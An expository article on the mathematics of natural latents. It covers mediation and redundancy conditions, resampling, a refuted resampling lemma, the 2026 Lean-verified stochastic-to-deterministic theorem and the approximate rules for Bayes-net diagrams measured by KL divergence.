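The weak error is much smaller, but it enters the theorems' bounds many times. *Stability of Natural Latents in Information Theoretic Terms* proves the central theorem for the weak version by bounding one term for each observable and adding up the bounds. Even with perfect mediation, the bound here is 24 × 0.030 = 0.73 bits. More measurements hardly help, because each weak error shrinks roughly as 1/n while the number of errors grows as n, so the total stays near 0.72 bits.

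With strong deterministic redundancy, the same post needs only two disjoint groups of observables, and its bound adds just two redundancy errors, regardless of the number of observables. Wentworth and Lorell adopted this version in September 2025. They stated their translation theorem for two observables, where strong and weak redundancy are the same, so the strong condition is still necessary as well as sufficient. They chose the deterministic form because the stochastic form had put what they call in the preface an "ugly and confusing caveat" on everything in the earlier paper.

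Many plausible latents fail the strong condition until the observables are grouped. *Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling* suggests treating 1,000 die rolls as two batches of 500. For the 24 measurements, using two batches of 12 reduces the strong error from 2.14 bits to ½ log₂(97/49) = 0.49 bits. Larger batches would not bring the error to zero, because the second batch always roughly doubles the precision, which adds about half a bit of information about the latent. When *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* presents a die's bias as a redund over two batches of 1,000 rolls, it therefore requires the bias only "to reasonable precision".

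## Latents that contain noise and latents that do not

A coin's bias to four binary digits and its bias to twenty are different latents, but both can meet the stochastic redundancy condition, because that condition allows noise in the latent. Wentworth and Lorell give three natural latents over 1,000 flips of a biased coin: the bias, the bias plus an unrelated die roll, and the bias plus the rainfall in Honolulu on 7 April 2033. All three carry the same information about the flips, but the rainfall does not determine the die roll.

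### Resampling

Two noisy latents can also depend on each other in ways that the mediation and redundancy conditions do not constrain, because P(Λ | X) specifies only how a latent relates to the observables.

In the shared-bit example, where X = (S, A) and Y = (S, B), we can add an unrelated fair bit N and define two latents, (S, N) and (S, M), where M is the exclusive-or of N and A. M is a coin toss to anyone who doesn't know N, so each latent is an exact stochastic natural latent. But together they reveal A, because N and M differ exactly when A is 1. Someone who already has the first latent therefore gains 1 bit about X from the second, and that bit is private to X.

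Resampling removes this link by replacing a latent with a fresh draw from P(Λ | X), made independently of everything else given the observables. A fresh draw of M is a new coin toss unconnected to N, so the two latents together now reveal only S. The new latent has the same joint distribution with the observables as the old one, so its errors are the same. Wentworth and Lorell say it lacks "side-channel" interactions with other variables.

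For a gas, the resampled temperature and pressure are the values someone would estimate from the observed chunks alone. For a coin, the resampled bias is a draw from the posterior distribution given the flips, not the coin's actual bias or the average frequency of heads. After resampling, given either of two stochastic natural latents, the other adds no information about the observables X, although each still contains its own noise.

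### The standard form

One way to remove the noise is to replace every value of Λ with the distribution it implies for the observables:

f(λ) = (x ↦ P(X = x | Λ = λ)).

Wentworth and Lorell call f(Λ) the standard form of the latent. A bias of 0.3 implies the same probabilities for the flips whether the die roll is 4 or 5, so f merges those two values of the latent. In the shared-bit example, f merges the four values of (S, N) into two, one for each value of S. Applying f to the standard form leaves it unchanged.

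This is the standard statistical fact that the likelihood function is a minimal sufficient statistic, but with the roles reversed, so that Λ is the data and X is the unknown. "Sufficient" means that f(Λ) keeps all the information Λ contains about X, and "minimal" means that any other sufficient summary of Λ determines f(Λ).

The standard form discards only information that is exactly irrelevant. If the die were even slightly correlated with the flips, its six values could imply six slightly different distributions, and f would keep all six. A coin's bias is already in standard form, because two different biases never imply the same probabilities for the flips, however close they are. So f keeps every digit of the bias, including digits too far past the decimal point for any realistic number of flips to reveal.

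### The entropy condition

The deterministic version of redundancy deals with both kinds of noise, because both add to its error, H(Λ|Xi). Wentworth and Lorell first used low entropy as an extra assumption, in a June 2024 addendum to their 2023 post, where they showed that two natural latents that are both nearly functions of the observables nearly determine each other. A month later, *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* made the assumption from the start. This shortened the proofs and improved the bounds, at the cost of some theoretical tools, notably resampling. (If Λ is exactly a function of the observables, a fresh draw always returns the value it already had.)

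The coin example shows what the condition excludes. Suppose every bias is equally likely beforehand, and each of the two observables is a batch of 1,000 flips. One batch gives about 4.4 bits of information about the bias, and the second adds about 0.5 bits. The errors below are approximate and measured in bits.

| Latent | Mediation error | Stochastic redundancy error | Deterministic redundancy error |
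|---|---|---|---|
| First binary digit of the bias | 2.93 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| First four digits | 0.54 | 0.15 | 0.51 |
| First ten digits | 0.00 | 0.50 | 5.6 |
| First twenty digits | 0.00 | 0.50 | 15.6 |

Digits beyond the tenth don't change the stochastic errors, but each adds a bit to the deterministic error. Keeping only the first digit leaves a large mediation error, because two batches from a coin known only to favour heads still share a lot of information. Four digits are a reasonable compromise. The mediation error and the two deterministic redundancy errors then total about 1.6 bits, compared with a total stochastic error of about 1.0 bits for the full bias.

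For this coin, discarding most of the noisy digits turns a stochastic natural latent into a deterministic one that is nearly as good. If something similar works for every distribution, we can consider only deterministic latents without losing much.

### The exact case

Suppose Λ satisfies the mediation and stochastic redundancy conditions for X1 and X2 with zero error. Then the posterior distribution over Λ is the same given X1 alone, X2 alone or both. Call this posterior Δ. Since Δ is a function of X1 and also a function of X2, it is an exact redund in the deterministic sense.

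Δ is also a mediator. First, each value λ is compatible with only one value of Δ. Otherwise λ could occur with some x1 that has one posterior and with some x2 that has another. Since X1 and X2 are independent given λ, x1 and x2 could then occur together, but observables that occur together have the same posterior. Second, λ is equally likely given any pair (x1, x2) with posterior δ, so learning λ when δ is already known does not change the relative probabilities of those pairs. Hence P(X1, X2 | λ) = P(X1, X2 | δ), where δ is the value compatible with λ. The left side factors into a term for X1 and a term for X2 by assumption, so the right side does too.

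The argument fails when the errors are positive, because it relies on some pairs having probability exactly zero. In April 2025, Wentworth and Lorell offered $500 for a proof of the approximate case: if some latent has stochastic errors of at most ε, then some latent has deterministic errors of roughly ε. The deterministic errors could be two or three times ε, but the bound had to hold for both large and small ε.

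### The proof with a factor of 9

They announced their own proof in August 2025, with a factor of 9. They first replaced the given latent with one that met one of the redundancy conditions exactly. They then looked for a latent of that kind whose errors could not be reduced further, and showed that merging its values would make it a function of the observables.

The first stage relied on a lemma from *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)*. Resampling here means drawing a new latent Λ′ from P(Λ | X1), so X2 adds no information about Λ′ once X1 is known. The lemma was supposed to show that the other redundancy error, I(Λ′;X1|X2), is at most 9ε if both redundancy errors of Λ are at most ε.

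The proof of the lemma began by replacing Λ with a blank most of the time. This multiplies every error by the same small factor, so it seemed enough to prove the inequality for tiny errors. When two distributions are nearly equal, the KL divergence between them is approximately proportional to the squared Euclidean distance between the square roots of their probabilities. Three steps, each of length at most √ε in suitable units, led from one relevant distribution to the other, so the total distance was at most 3√ε and its square was at most 9ε.

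Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood had planned to try for the bounty but studied the proof instead. In *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent*, they report finding a fatal flaw in it after about 20 hours. The Euclidean approximation requires the ratio of the two probabilities to be close to 1, but hiding the latent makes the probabilities small without changing their ratio. Suppose two distributions give an event the probabilities 0.8z and 0.1z. As z shrinks, the KL divergence goes to zero but stays about 44% larger than the approximation. Replacing 0.1 with a small enough number makes the discrepancy arbitrarily large.

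The lemma itself is false, as a fire alarm example shows. Suppose there is a fire on a fraction n of days, and the alarm rings on all of those days and on equally many days without a fire. The observables are the alarm and the fire, and Λ is a copy of the fire. Mediation is exact, and the fire determines Λ. Someone who only hears the alarm has 1 bit of uncertainty about Λ on the days when it rings, so the only nonzero error is 2n bits.

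Now resample Λ from the alarm alone. Whenever the alarm rings, a coin toss decides Λ′. On half of the false alarms, Λ′ indicates a fire although there is none. This is rare, but it tells someone who knows there is no fire that the alarm must have rung, which was very improbable. For small n, the new error exceeds the old one by a factor of about

¼ log₂(1/n) + 0.11.

The factor is 5.1 if n is one in a million and 10.1 if n is one in a trillion, and it has no upper limit. (The lemma assumed that every combination of values has positive probability, but giving the impossible ones a minute probability barely changes the errors.)

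Gillen and Harwood's first counterexample also had a ratio above 10, and they and David Lorell found stronger ones in which the ratio had no limit. Lorell and Wentworth had found examples of this kind earlier, with nearly all the probability on a single outcome, but both pairs of researchers had at first attributed the high ratios to numerical error. Lorell and Wentworth thought there was a more than 80% chance that the problem was a fatal flaw in a large part of their theory. At the end of October 2025, Lorell proved a version of the lemma that measures errors by the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each distribution with the average of the two and cannot exceed 1 bit. He was unsure whether this was the right measure of error for latents.

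The September 2025 paper appeared after the proof was announced and before the flaw was discovered, but its theorems do not depend on the lemma. Wentworth and Lorell use the deterministic condition throughout and never resample a latent or convert a stochastic one. The flaw left open whether their definition excludes good latents that have no deterministic substitute.

### Evidence that the conjecture was still true

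A false lemma does not make the conjecture false. In the fire alarm example, the original Λ is already a good deterministic latent. Gillen and Harwood tried to prove the conjecture by another route, starting from latents that are always available: a constant, whose only error is I(X;Y), and copies of X and Y, whose only errors are H(X|Y) and H(Y|X). As Harwood, in *Alfred Harwood's Shortform*, points out, there is therefore always a deterministic latent with an error of at most

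min[I(X;Y), H(X|Y), H(Y|X)].

For the noisy copy, the minimum of the three quantities is 0.469 bits. The conjecture would follow if every stochastic latent's error were at least some fixed fraction of this minimum. But a commenter noticed that this bound fails for strings that share half their bits. In the shortest case, the shared-bit example, all three quantities are 1 bit, yet S is an exact natural latent.

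Their numerical searches were more encouraging. For pairs of binary variables, the best deterministic latent had at most about 1.82 times the total error of the best stochastic one. Searches over variables with three values gave ratios of around 1.79, although the optimiser often got stuck in poor solutions.

The noisy copy comes close to the worst binary case. When X and Y agree, Λ takes their common value with probability 0.96 and the opposite value with probability 0.04. When they disagree, a coin toss determines Λ. The mediation error is 0.059 bits and each stochastic redundancy error is 0.105 bits, for a total of 0.269. This is below the hidden bit's total of 0.342 because the extra noise lowers the redundancy errors by more than it raises the mediation error. The best deterministic function of X and Y is a copy of either one, with a total of 0.469 bits, 1.75 times the noisy copy's total.

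### The theorem of August 2026

In August 2026, Lorell announced a proof that he had produced over about a month with the help of large language models. It is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. The theorem states that there is a constant C for which the following holds. For any joint distribution over two observables X and Y with finitely many values, there is a function Γ = f(X, Y) such that, for every latent Λ,

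I(X;Y|Γ) + H(Γ|X) + H(Γ|Y) ≤ C · [I(X;Y|Λ) + I(Λ;Y|X) + I(Λ;X|Y)].

The constant does not depend on the distribution or on the number of values X and Y can take. Lorell's first proof gave C = 1771.

A computer has checked the steps, so the main remaining risk is that the Lean statement differs from the intended one. A commenter who had independently formalised the conjecture before the announcement connected Lorell's proof to his own version and confirmed that it worked. The computer check doesn't explain why the theorem is true, and Lorell considered the proof too ugly to write out in prose. He wants a constructive proof that would show how to find f.

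The theorem's bound is 1771 times the total stochastic error, so it is useful only when that error is very small. For the noisy copy, the theorem guarantees a deterministic latent with a total error of at most 476 bits, while a copy of X has a total error of 0.469 bits. Even a total stochastic error of 0.001 bits gives a bound of 1.77 bits, which is more than the entropy of many latents that people care about.

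Commenters on the announcement have since reported smaller values of C, first 698 and later 96, which would reduce the bound in the last example to 0.096 bits. One commenter also reported a Lean proof that C must be at least 1.948, slightly above the value of about 1.838 that Lorell had found in numerical tests. Lorell expects the true value for two observables to be between 2 and 5. Another result from the thread extends the theorem to any number of observables, for both weak and strong redundancy, with a constant that depends on their number.

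### Why the theorem adds up the errors

The theorem compares total errors, so Γ may have a larger mediation error than Λ as long as its redundancy errors compensate. One commenter would have preferred a version in which Γ has no more mediation error than Λ and at most a fixed multiple of Λ's redundancy error. The noisy copy shows that no such version can be true.

Let V be a latent that reveals X with probability λ and is otherwise blank, as decided by an independent biased coin. When V is blank, X and Y are as dependent as ever, and when it reveals X, they are independent. Someone who knows X learns nothing more about V from Y, while someone who knows only Y lacks H(X|Y) bits whenever V reveals X. The errors are

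I(X;Y|V) = (1 − λ) × 0.531, I(V;Y|X) = 0, I(V;X|Y) = λ × 0.469.

A function Γ of X and Y with no more mediation error than V can't be constant, because a constant has the full 0.531 bits of mediation error. The four pairs can be arranged in a ring, (0,0), (0,1), (1,1), (1,0), so that neighbours share the value of either X or Y. Wherever Γ differs between two neighbours, the value they share doesn't determine Γ, and this adds 0.469/2 bits to the sum of the redundancy errors, H(Γ|X) + H(Γ|Y). A non-constant Γ must change at least twice around the ring, so the sum is at least 0.469 bits.

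The redundancy error of V is λ × 0.469, so the ratio of any eligible Γ's redundancy error to V's is at least 1/λ. If λ is 0.01, V has a redundancy error of 0.0047 bits, and every eligible Γ has at least 100 times as much. The ratio exceeds any proposed multiple when λ is small enough.

V achieves this by time-sharing: it uses its own coin to be a constant most of the time and a copy of X the rest of the time, and its errors are the corresponding weighted averages. A deterministic function has to be one or the other. V's total error is a weighted average of 0.531 bits for the constant and 0.469 bits for the copy, so it is never lower than the copy's. A deterministic function can also do the job if slightly more mediation error is allowed. At λ = 0.01, an extra 0.0053 bits makes the constant eligible, and its redundancy error is zero.

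## Measuring approximation with diagrams and KL divergence

Mediation and redundancy errors can meaningfully be added because both are KL divergences of the same form. Each compares the true distribution with a product of simpler factors, which a Bayes net represents as a diagram. The diagram shows variables joined by arrows that never form a loop, and a variable's parents are the variables with arrows into it.

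People normally use Bayes nets to define distributions. In a textbook example, arrows run from the season to rain and to a sprinkler, from both of those to a wet pavement, and from the wet pavement to a slippery one. The drawing and five tables of probabilities together define a joint distribution. In *Some Rules for an Algebra of Bayes Nets* (2023), Wentworth and Lorell instead take the joint distribution P as given and use the drawing, or diagram, to express a property that P may or may not have. P satisfies a diagram if

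P(X1, ..., Xn) = ∏ P(Xj | pa(j)),

where pa(j) stands for the parents of Xj. The standard term, as Li (2024) explains in *A Pair of Bayesian Network Structures has Undecidable Conditional Independencies*, is that the diagram is an I-map, or independency map, of P.

Only the missing arrows constrain P. If every pair of variables has an arrow between them, the product is the chain rule of probability, so every distribution satisfies the diagram. An arrow permits dependence without requiring it, so a distribution whose variables are all independent satisfies every diagram. Arrows also don't imply causation.

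If the equation holds only approximately, the error of the diagram is

D(P ‖ ∏ P(Xj | pa(j))).

### One term for each variable

List the variables in an order that respects the diagram, so that parents always come before their children, and write X<i for the variables before Xi. By the chain rule, P(X) = ∏ P(Xi | X<i). Inside the logarithm, the ratio of the two products becomes a sum:

D(P ‖ ∏ P(Xi | pa(i))) = Σ E[log₂ (P(Xi | X<i) / P(Xi | pa(i)))] = Σ [H(Xi | pa(i)) − H(Xi | X<i)].

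Since the parents of Xi are among the earlier variables, each difference is a conditional mutual information, I(Xi; X<i | pa(i)). This is the information about Xi that the earlier variables contain beyond what its parents contain. Each term is zero or positive, and most of the proofs below depend on that.

The mediation condition is the diagram with an arrow from Λ to each observable. For two observables, the only nonzero term in its error is the X2 term, I(X2;X1|Λ). Stochastic redundancy is the chain X2 → X1 → Λ, whose error is I(Λ;X2|X1).

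Deterministic redundancy needs an unusual diagram, Y ← X → Y, in which the same variable appears twice. The true distribution gives the triple (x, y, y) the probability P(x, y), and gives zero to any triple in which the two copies of Y differ. The diagram's product gives (x, y, y) the probability P(x) · P(y|x)², as if someone had drawn the two copies separately. The error is therefore

Σ P(x,y) log₂ [P(x)P(y|x) / (P(x)P(y|x)²)] = Σ P(x,y) log₂ (1/P(y|x)) = H(Y|X).

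In the noisy copy, two separate draws of Y given X would disagree 18% of the time, and the error is 0.469 bits. The error is zero only if separate draws always agree, which means Y is a function of X. So a latent Λ is a redund in the deterministic sense if P satisfies Λ ← Xi → Λ for every i.

### Changing the root of a chain

Wentworth and Lorell wanted to write proofs as sequences of diagrams, each with an error attached. Their simplest rule concerns chains such as X1 → X2 → X3 → X4. They picture a widget on an assembly line, where Xi is its condition after step i, and a misplaced hole at one step can make a part fit badly at the next. The chain requires each condition to depend on the past only through the previous condition. (A day of power cuts that disturbed every step would violate this.)

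The same distribution satisfies the chain X1 ← X2 ← X3 → X4, which starts at step 3. Nothing physical travels backwards, but someone could simulate the line by drawing the widget's condition after step 3, then working back to steps 2 and 1 and forward to step 4. The rule follows from

P(Xk) P(Xk+1 | Xk) = P(Xk, Xk+1) = P(Xk+1) P(Xk | Xk+1).

Replacing the left side with the right moves the root one step along without changing the product, so any variable can be the root without changing the error. For stochastic redundancy, the diagrams X2 → X1 → Λ and Λ → X1 → X2 are therefore interchangeable.

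### The Frankenstein rule

The Frankenstein rule builds a new diagram from parts of others. Suppose P satisfies several diagrams over the same variables, and one ordering of the variables respects all of them. Then for each variable we can take the incoming arrows from any of the diagrams, and P satisfies the resulting diagram. If the original diagrams hold to within ε1, ..., εm, the new one holds to within ε1 + ... + εm.

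To prove this, number the variables in the shared order. Let e(i,j) = I(Xi; X<i | paj(i)) be the term for variable Xi in diagram j, and let σ(i) be the diagram that supplies the arrows into Xi. The shared order also respects the new diagram, so there are no loops and its error is the sum of the terms e(i,σ(i)). Adding the unused terms can only increase this sum:

Σi e(i,σ(i)) ≤ Σi Σj e(i,j) = Σj (error of diagram j) ≤ Σj εj.

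The shared order is essential. Every distribution of two variables satisfies both X → Y and Y → X with zero error. If we took the arrows into X from X → Y and the arrows into Y from Y → X, the combined diagram would have no arrows, which would imply that X and Y are independent. For the noisy copy, that conclusion has an error of 0.531 bits.

For an example with three variables, let A be a fair bit, and let B match A with probability 0.6. If A and B match, C equals B with probability 0.9, and otherwise it equals B with probability 0.7. The diagram A → C ← B leaves out the link between A and B, so its error is

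I(A;B) = 1 − h(0.4) = 0.029 bits.

The chain A → B → C leaves out the direct link from A to C. Given B, C equals B with probability 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.82, so the error is

I(A;C|B) = h(0.18) − 0.6 h(0.1) − 0.4 h(0.3) = 0.680 − 0.634 = 0.046 bits.

Because the order A, B, C respects both diagrams, we can give B no incoming arrows, as in A → C ← B, and give C only the arrow from B, as in the chain. A is then unconnected to B and C.

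| Diagram | Term for B | Term for C | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A → C ← B | 0.029 | 0 | 0.029 |
| A → B → C | 0 | 0.046 | 0.046 |
| B → C, with A unconnected | 0.029 | 0.046 | 0.075 |
| All three arrows | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the third row, the error equals the sum of the first two errors, so the rule's bound is tight here. The combined diagram means that A is independent of the pair (B, C), which neither starting diagram implies. The last row combines the diagrams the opposite way, with the arrow into B taken from the chain and the arrows into C taken from A → C ← B. This diagram has no error, but the simple rule still gives a bound of 0.075 bits. Wentworth and Lorell therefore also give a finer version, which adds only the terms for the arrows used.

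The joint independence rule is a special case. If each of n variables has at most εi bits of mutual information with all the others together, then all n are jointly independent to within Σ εi bits. The derivation uses one diagram for each variable, in which that variable is unconnected and all the others are fully connected. The combined diagram takes the arrows into each variable from that variable's own diagram. There are none, so the combined diagram has no arrows. The same derivation gives a conditional version if every variable has an extra parent.

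The bound can be loose. For the two coin flips and the record of whether they match, each variable has 1 bit of mutual information with the other two together, so the rule gives 3 bits. The finer version gives the true error of 1 bit, because only the term for the last variable is nonzero.

### Factorisation transfer and bookkeeping

A diagram's error measures how far P is from a particular product of P's own conditional probabilities. But someone may know only that P is close to a different distribution Q that satisfies the diagram exactly. For instance, Q might describe independent rolls of a fair die, while P describes the real rolls, which are slightly biased and correlated. By the factorisation transfer rule, P then satisfies the diagram with an error of at most D(P‖Q).

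Because Q satisfies the diagram, Q(X) = ∏ Q(Xi | pa(i)). Multiplying and dividing by P's own product gives

D(P‖Q) = E[log₂ (P(X) / ∏ P(Xi | pa(i)))] + Σ E[log₂ (P(Xi | pa(i)) / Q(Xi | pa(i)))].

The first part is the diagram's error. Each term of the sum is an average KL divergence between two distributions of Xi given its parents, so the sum can't be negative, and the error is at most D(P‖Q).

Modeling the noisy copy as two independent bits, each equal to 1 with probability 0.6, gives a divergence of 0.590 bits. Of this, 0.531 bits come from treating the two bits as independent and 0.059 from using the wrong frequency. Changing 0.6 to 0.5 removes the second part, but the first remains for any Q that treats the bits as independent. A diagram's error is thus the smallest KL divergence from P to any distribution that satisfies the diagram.

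Many routine inferences from one Bayes net follow from transfer. In 2023, Wentworth and Lorell listed several of them as separate "bookkeeping" rules. For example, adding an arrow never increases the error, and neither does merging two variables into one node that inherits all their arrows, as long as the change creates no loop. In October 2024, they replaced the list with one theorem. If every distribution that satisfies diagram G1 exactly also satisfies G2 exactly, then for any distribution P, the error of G2 is at most the error of G1.

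The proof defines Q as the product of P's conditional distributions specified by G1. Q satisfies G1 exactly, so by assumption it also satisfies G2. By transfer, the error of G2 is then at most D(P‖Q), which is the error of G1.

In particular, the theorem covers d-separation, a standard procedure that finds every conditional independence a diagram implies by checking its paths. Kenig (2021), in *Approximate Implication with d-Separation*, had already proved for this case that if d-separation shows A and B are independent given C, then I(A;B|C) is at most the sum of the diagram's terms. Kenig also found a family of cases in which I(A;B|C) equals that sum.

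### Joining diagrams with different variables

Sometimes two diagrams share only some of their variables. An engineer might have one diagram for the inside of a control system and another for its environment, both of which include the sensors and actuators. Call the internal variables U, the environmental ones V and the shared ones W. The stitching rule joins the diagrams if U and V are nearly independent given W. (W is then an approximate Markov blanket between them.)

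Each internal variable keeps its parents from the system diagram, and each environmental variable keeps its parents from the environment diagram. A shared variable takes its parents from the side where it has a parent outside W, or from either side if it has none. No shared variable may have outside parents on both sides, and one ordering has to respect both diagrams. The joined diagram then holds to within

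ε(system) + ε(environment) + I(U;V|W).

The proof starts with the blanket's product, P(U,W)P(V,W)/P(W), whose error is I(U;V|W). Replacing P(U,W) and P(V,W) with the products from their diagrams adds exactly those diagrams' errors. Each shared variable now has two factors, and the joined diagram keeps only one of them. The discarded factors involve only shared variables, because of the rule about outside parents, and the common ordering ensures that they multiply to a proper distribution over W. The total error is therefore the joined diagram's error plus the KL divergence of this distribution from P(W). Since that divergence can't be negative, the joined diagram's error is at most the total.

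In September 2025, Wentworth and Lorell added the "dangly bit" lemma, which attaches another variable to a diagram. Suppose Y is nearly a function of X, so Y ← X → Y has a small error ε, and some other diagram containing X holds to within ε′. We can then hang a copy of Y from X in that diagram, and the result holds to within ε + ε′. If Z stands for the diagram's other variables, the extra term is

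I(Y;Z|X) ≤ H(Y|X) ≤ ε.

The first inequality becomes an equality if Z already contains a copy of Y. Wentworth and Lorell use repeated copies to attach one redund to several observables in the same diagram in their proof that a mediator determines any redund.

### A rule that was wrong

The 2023 list of bookkeeping rules included a false one. It allowed any reordering of the variables within a complete subgraph (a set of variables with an arrow between every pair), as long as no loop appeared.

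A chain of three variables shows the problem. In W → A → B, the variables A and B form a complete subgraph, and reversing the arrow between them gives W → A ← B, which has no loop. Suppose all three variables are copies of one fair bit. The original chain holds exactly, since W reveals nothing more about B once A is known. The new diagram requires W and B to be independent, but they share 1 bit of information, so its error is 1 bit. The false rule implies that the error should be zero.

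Wentworth and Lorell traced the mistake with help from a reader named Oli and added a correction to the post. Reordering is safe if no arrows enter the subgraph from outside, because its factors then multiply to its joint distribution whichever order is used. It is also safe if every variable in the subgraph has the same outside parents, because the factors then multiply to the joint distribution given those parents. The example met neither condition, since W was a parent of A but not of B. Wentworth and Lorell had devised the rules for a proof that needed only the version with no incoming arrows.

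The 2024 bookkeeping theorem makes this kind of mistake easier to avoid because it requires checking that every distribution that satisfies the old diagram exactly also satisfies the new one. The three copies of a bit satisfy the old diagram exactly but not the new one.

### Two factorisations in succession

KL divergence is not a distance in the ordinary sense. It isn't symmetric, and it does not obey the triangle inequality, by which a direct route is never longer than a detour. For three coins that land heads with probabilities 0.5, 0.1 and 0.01,

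D(0.5‖0.1) + D(0.1‖0.01) = 0.737 + 0.208 = 0.945 bits, but D(0.5‖0.01) = 2.329 bits.

KL divergence is not a distance, so we can't use a single general argument to add up the errors of successive approximations, and each rule needs its own proof. The rules above mostly avoid this problem by measuring every diagram's error from the same true distribution P. That doesn't help when a proof replaces P with an approximation and then approximates the result.

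In 2025, Wentworth and Lorell studied replacements of this kind while trying to repair the withdrawn resampling proof. Starting from P, suppose someone redraws Λ using X1 alone, which gives Q = P(X) P(Λ|X1), and then redraws it from Q using X2 alone, which gives R = P(X) Q(Λ|X2). Let S = P(X) P(Λ|X2) be the result of redrawing Λ from P using only X2. They proved that

D(P‖R) ≤ D(P‖Q) + D(P‖S).

The right-hand side is the sum of the two stochastic redundancy errors of Λ. Redrawing Λ from X2 turns P into S and Q into R, and averaging over X1 in this way never increases a KL divergence, so D(S‖R) ≤ D(P‖Q). The ratio S/R depends only on X2 and Λ, which have the same joint distribution under P and S, so log(S/R) has the same expectation under both. Therefore D(P‖R) = D(P‖S) + D(S‖R).

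For the hidden bit in the noisy copy, the two redundancy errors are 0.171 bits each, so the limit on D(P‖R) is 0.342 bits. Its actual value is 0.231 bits.

The theorem holds only when the final result is compared with P. In the fire alarm example, where fires occur on a small fraction n of days, D(P‖R) is about 1.72n bits, below the bound of 2n. But the false resampling lemma needed a bound on D(Q‖R), which exceeds any fixed multiple of 2n if n is small enough.

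Wentworth and Lorell had hoped for a similar bound for any two diagrams, with the total error at most some constant times the sum of the separate errors. Lorell found numerical counterexamples to this general bound. Numerical tests still supported a narrower version that combines one redundancy diagram with mediation, but the 2025 proof covers only the combination of two redundancy diagrams.

### Whether the list of rules could be complete

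In a review of the 2023 post, the AI alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy asked whether the rules could be fully classified and whether they follow from category theory, which studies mathematical structures through how the maps between them combine. She later made the first question more precise by asking how hard it is to compute whether a given Bayes net follows from a set of others. If a fixed set of basic moves generated every such inference and the number of moves needed were bounded, she expected the problem to be in NP, meaning a computer could quickly check a proposed derivation.

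For exact inferences from a single diagram, d-separation is a complete and fast method. But Li proved that no algorithm can decide, in every case, whether two diagrams together imply a third. If standard set theory is consistent, Li's method can even produce two enormous diagrams and a conditional independence such that set theory can neither prove nor disprove that the diagrams imply it.

This means that no complete list of rules exists that a computer could apply mechanically. A computer can already look for counterexamples by trying variables with two values, then three, and so on, as *On the Complexity of the Conditional Independence Implication Problem With Bounded Cardinalities* (2024) describes. If a complete list existed, the computer could search for a derivation at the same time, and one of the searches would always succeed, giving the algorithm that Li proved impossible. The result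 depends on letting the variables have any finite number of values. With a fixed limit on that number, the question is decidable, though possibly very slow to answer.

Even completeness would not be enough for approximate proofs. *Integrity Constraints Revisited* (2018) studies when an exact implication still holds approximately, with an error at most a constant times the sum of the errors in its assumptions. The bookkeeping theorem guarantees this for one diagram, with a constant of 1. For some combinations of independences, no such constant exists, and Kenig cites a case with only four variables. Any new exact rule for combining diagrams therefore needs a separate proof that it also holds approximately.

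The replies about category theory were more encouraging. Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel had heard that a Bayes net is "just" a structure-preserving map from an abstract category into one made of probability spaces and random processes. Kosoy thought this was probably right but asked whether the rules could be derived in any Markov category, an abstract setting for copying, discarding and connecting random processes. Lorxus, a commenter who had spent a summer on this approach, replied that most of the rules make good sense there, with factorisation transfer being trivial and joint independence following as a short lemma. But Lorxus expected that the Frankenstein and stitching rules would have to be added as assumptions, and doubted that a full classification exists.

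Kosoy then pointed out that the two questions might have different answers, because some rules could hold for Bayes nets but fail in a more abstract setting. An abstract derivation of the approximate rules would also need a measure of error. Zhang's *A Markov Categorical Framework for Language Modeling* uses a Markov category equipped with statistical divergences, which can be used to define entropy and mutual information.

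## What follows when both conditions hold

The central theorem about natural latents is that a mediator determines every redund. Wentworth and Lorell picture the mediator as a pipe between X1 and X2. Anyone can read a redund at either end, and the pipe is the only route between them, so the pipe must contain the redund's information.

In the exact case, a mediator determines any redund. Let Λ be a mediator and Λ′ = f1(X1) = f2(X2) a redund, and fix a value λ of Λ. X1 and X2 are independent given λ, so any x1 that is possible given λ can occur together with any x2 that is possible given λ. Values that can occur together must give the same Λ′, so f1(x1) = f2(x2) for every such pair, and f1 is therefore constant over the values of X1 that are possible given λ. Applying f1 to any of these values gives Λ′.

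### The theorem with errors

For any two observables and any two latents,

H(Λ′|Λ) ≤ I(X1;X2|Λ) + H(Λ′|X1) + H(Λ′|X2).

The right-hand side is the mediation error of Λ plus the two redundancy errors of Λ′. To prove the inequality, first split the left-hand side into what X1 would reveal about Λ′ and what would remain uncertain:

H(Λ′|Λ) = I(Λ′;X1|Λ) + H(Λ′|X1,Λ).

The last term is at most H(Λ′|X1), because dropping Λ can only increase the uncertainty. For the other term, Λ′ and X2 together contain at least as much information about X1 as Λ′ alone, so

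I(Λ′;X1|Λ) ≤ I(Λ′,X2;X1|Λ) = I(X1;X2|Λ) + I(Λ′;X1|X2,Λ).

The last term here is at most H(Λ′|X2), which completes the proof.

The bound can be tight. For the noisy copy, let Λ be a constant and Λ′ be X. The errors are 0.531, 0 and 0.469 bits, which add up to 1 bit. This equals the true uncertainty about X given Λ, since a constant carries no information about X. With the hidden bit as Λ instead, the bound is 0.469 bits and the true value is 0.298 bits.

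Both redundancy errors have to be small. In the shared-bit example, S is an exact mediator, and Alice's private bit A is a function of X, so the error H(A|X) is zero. But A is independent of S, and the one bit of uncertainty that remains about A given S equals the other error, H(A|Y).

Wentworth and Lorell prove the theorem with diagrams. They start from X1 ← Λ → X2 and use the dangly bit lemma twice, to hang one copy of Λ′ from X1 and another from X2. This gives

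Λ′ ← X1 ← Λ → X2 → Λ′,

with an error of at most the sum of the three errors. In any distribution that satisfies this diagram exactly, the two ends are independent given Λ. The same total therefore bounds the error of Λ′ ← Λ → Λ′, which is H(Λ′|Λ).

Wentworth and Lorell's March 2025 draft has a version for noisy latents, in which the mediator "bottlenecks" the redund, meaning that once Λ is known, Λ′ adds almost no information about the observables. This version requires the two latents to be independent given X, which resampling ensures, and its bound is twice the sum of the errors. The deterministic theorem holds regardless of how the two latents are related.

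### The smallest mediator and the largest redund

A natural latent is a redund, so every mediator determines it. It is also a mediator, so it determines every redund. No mediator therefore contains less information than a natural latent, and no redund contains more. In the shared-bit example, X, Y, the pair (X, Y), and S with a lottery number attached are all mediators, and S is a function of each. The only exact redunds are S, relabelled versions of S, and constants.

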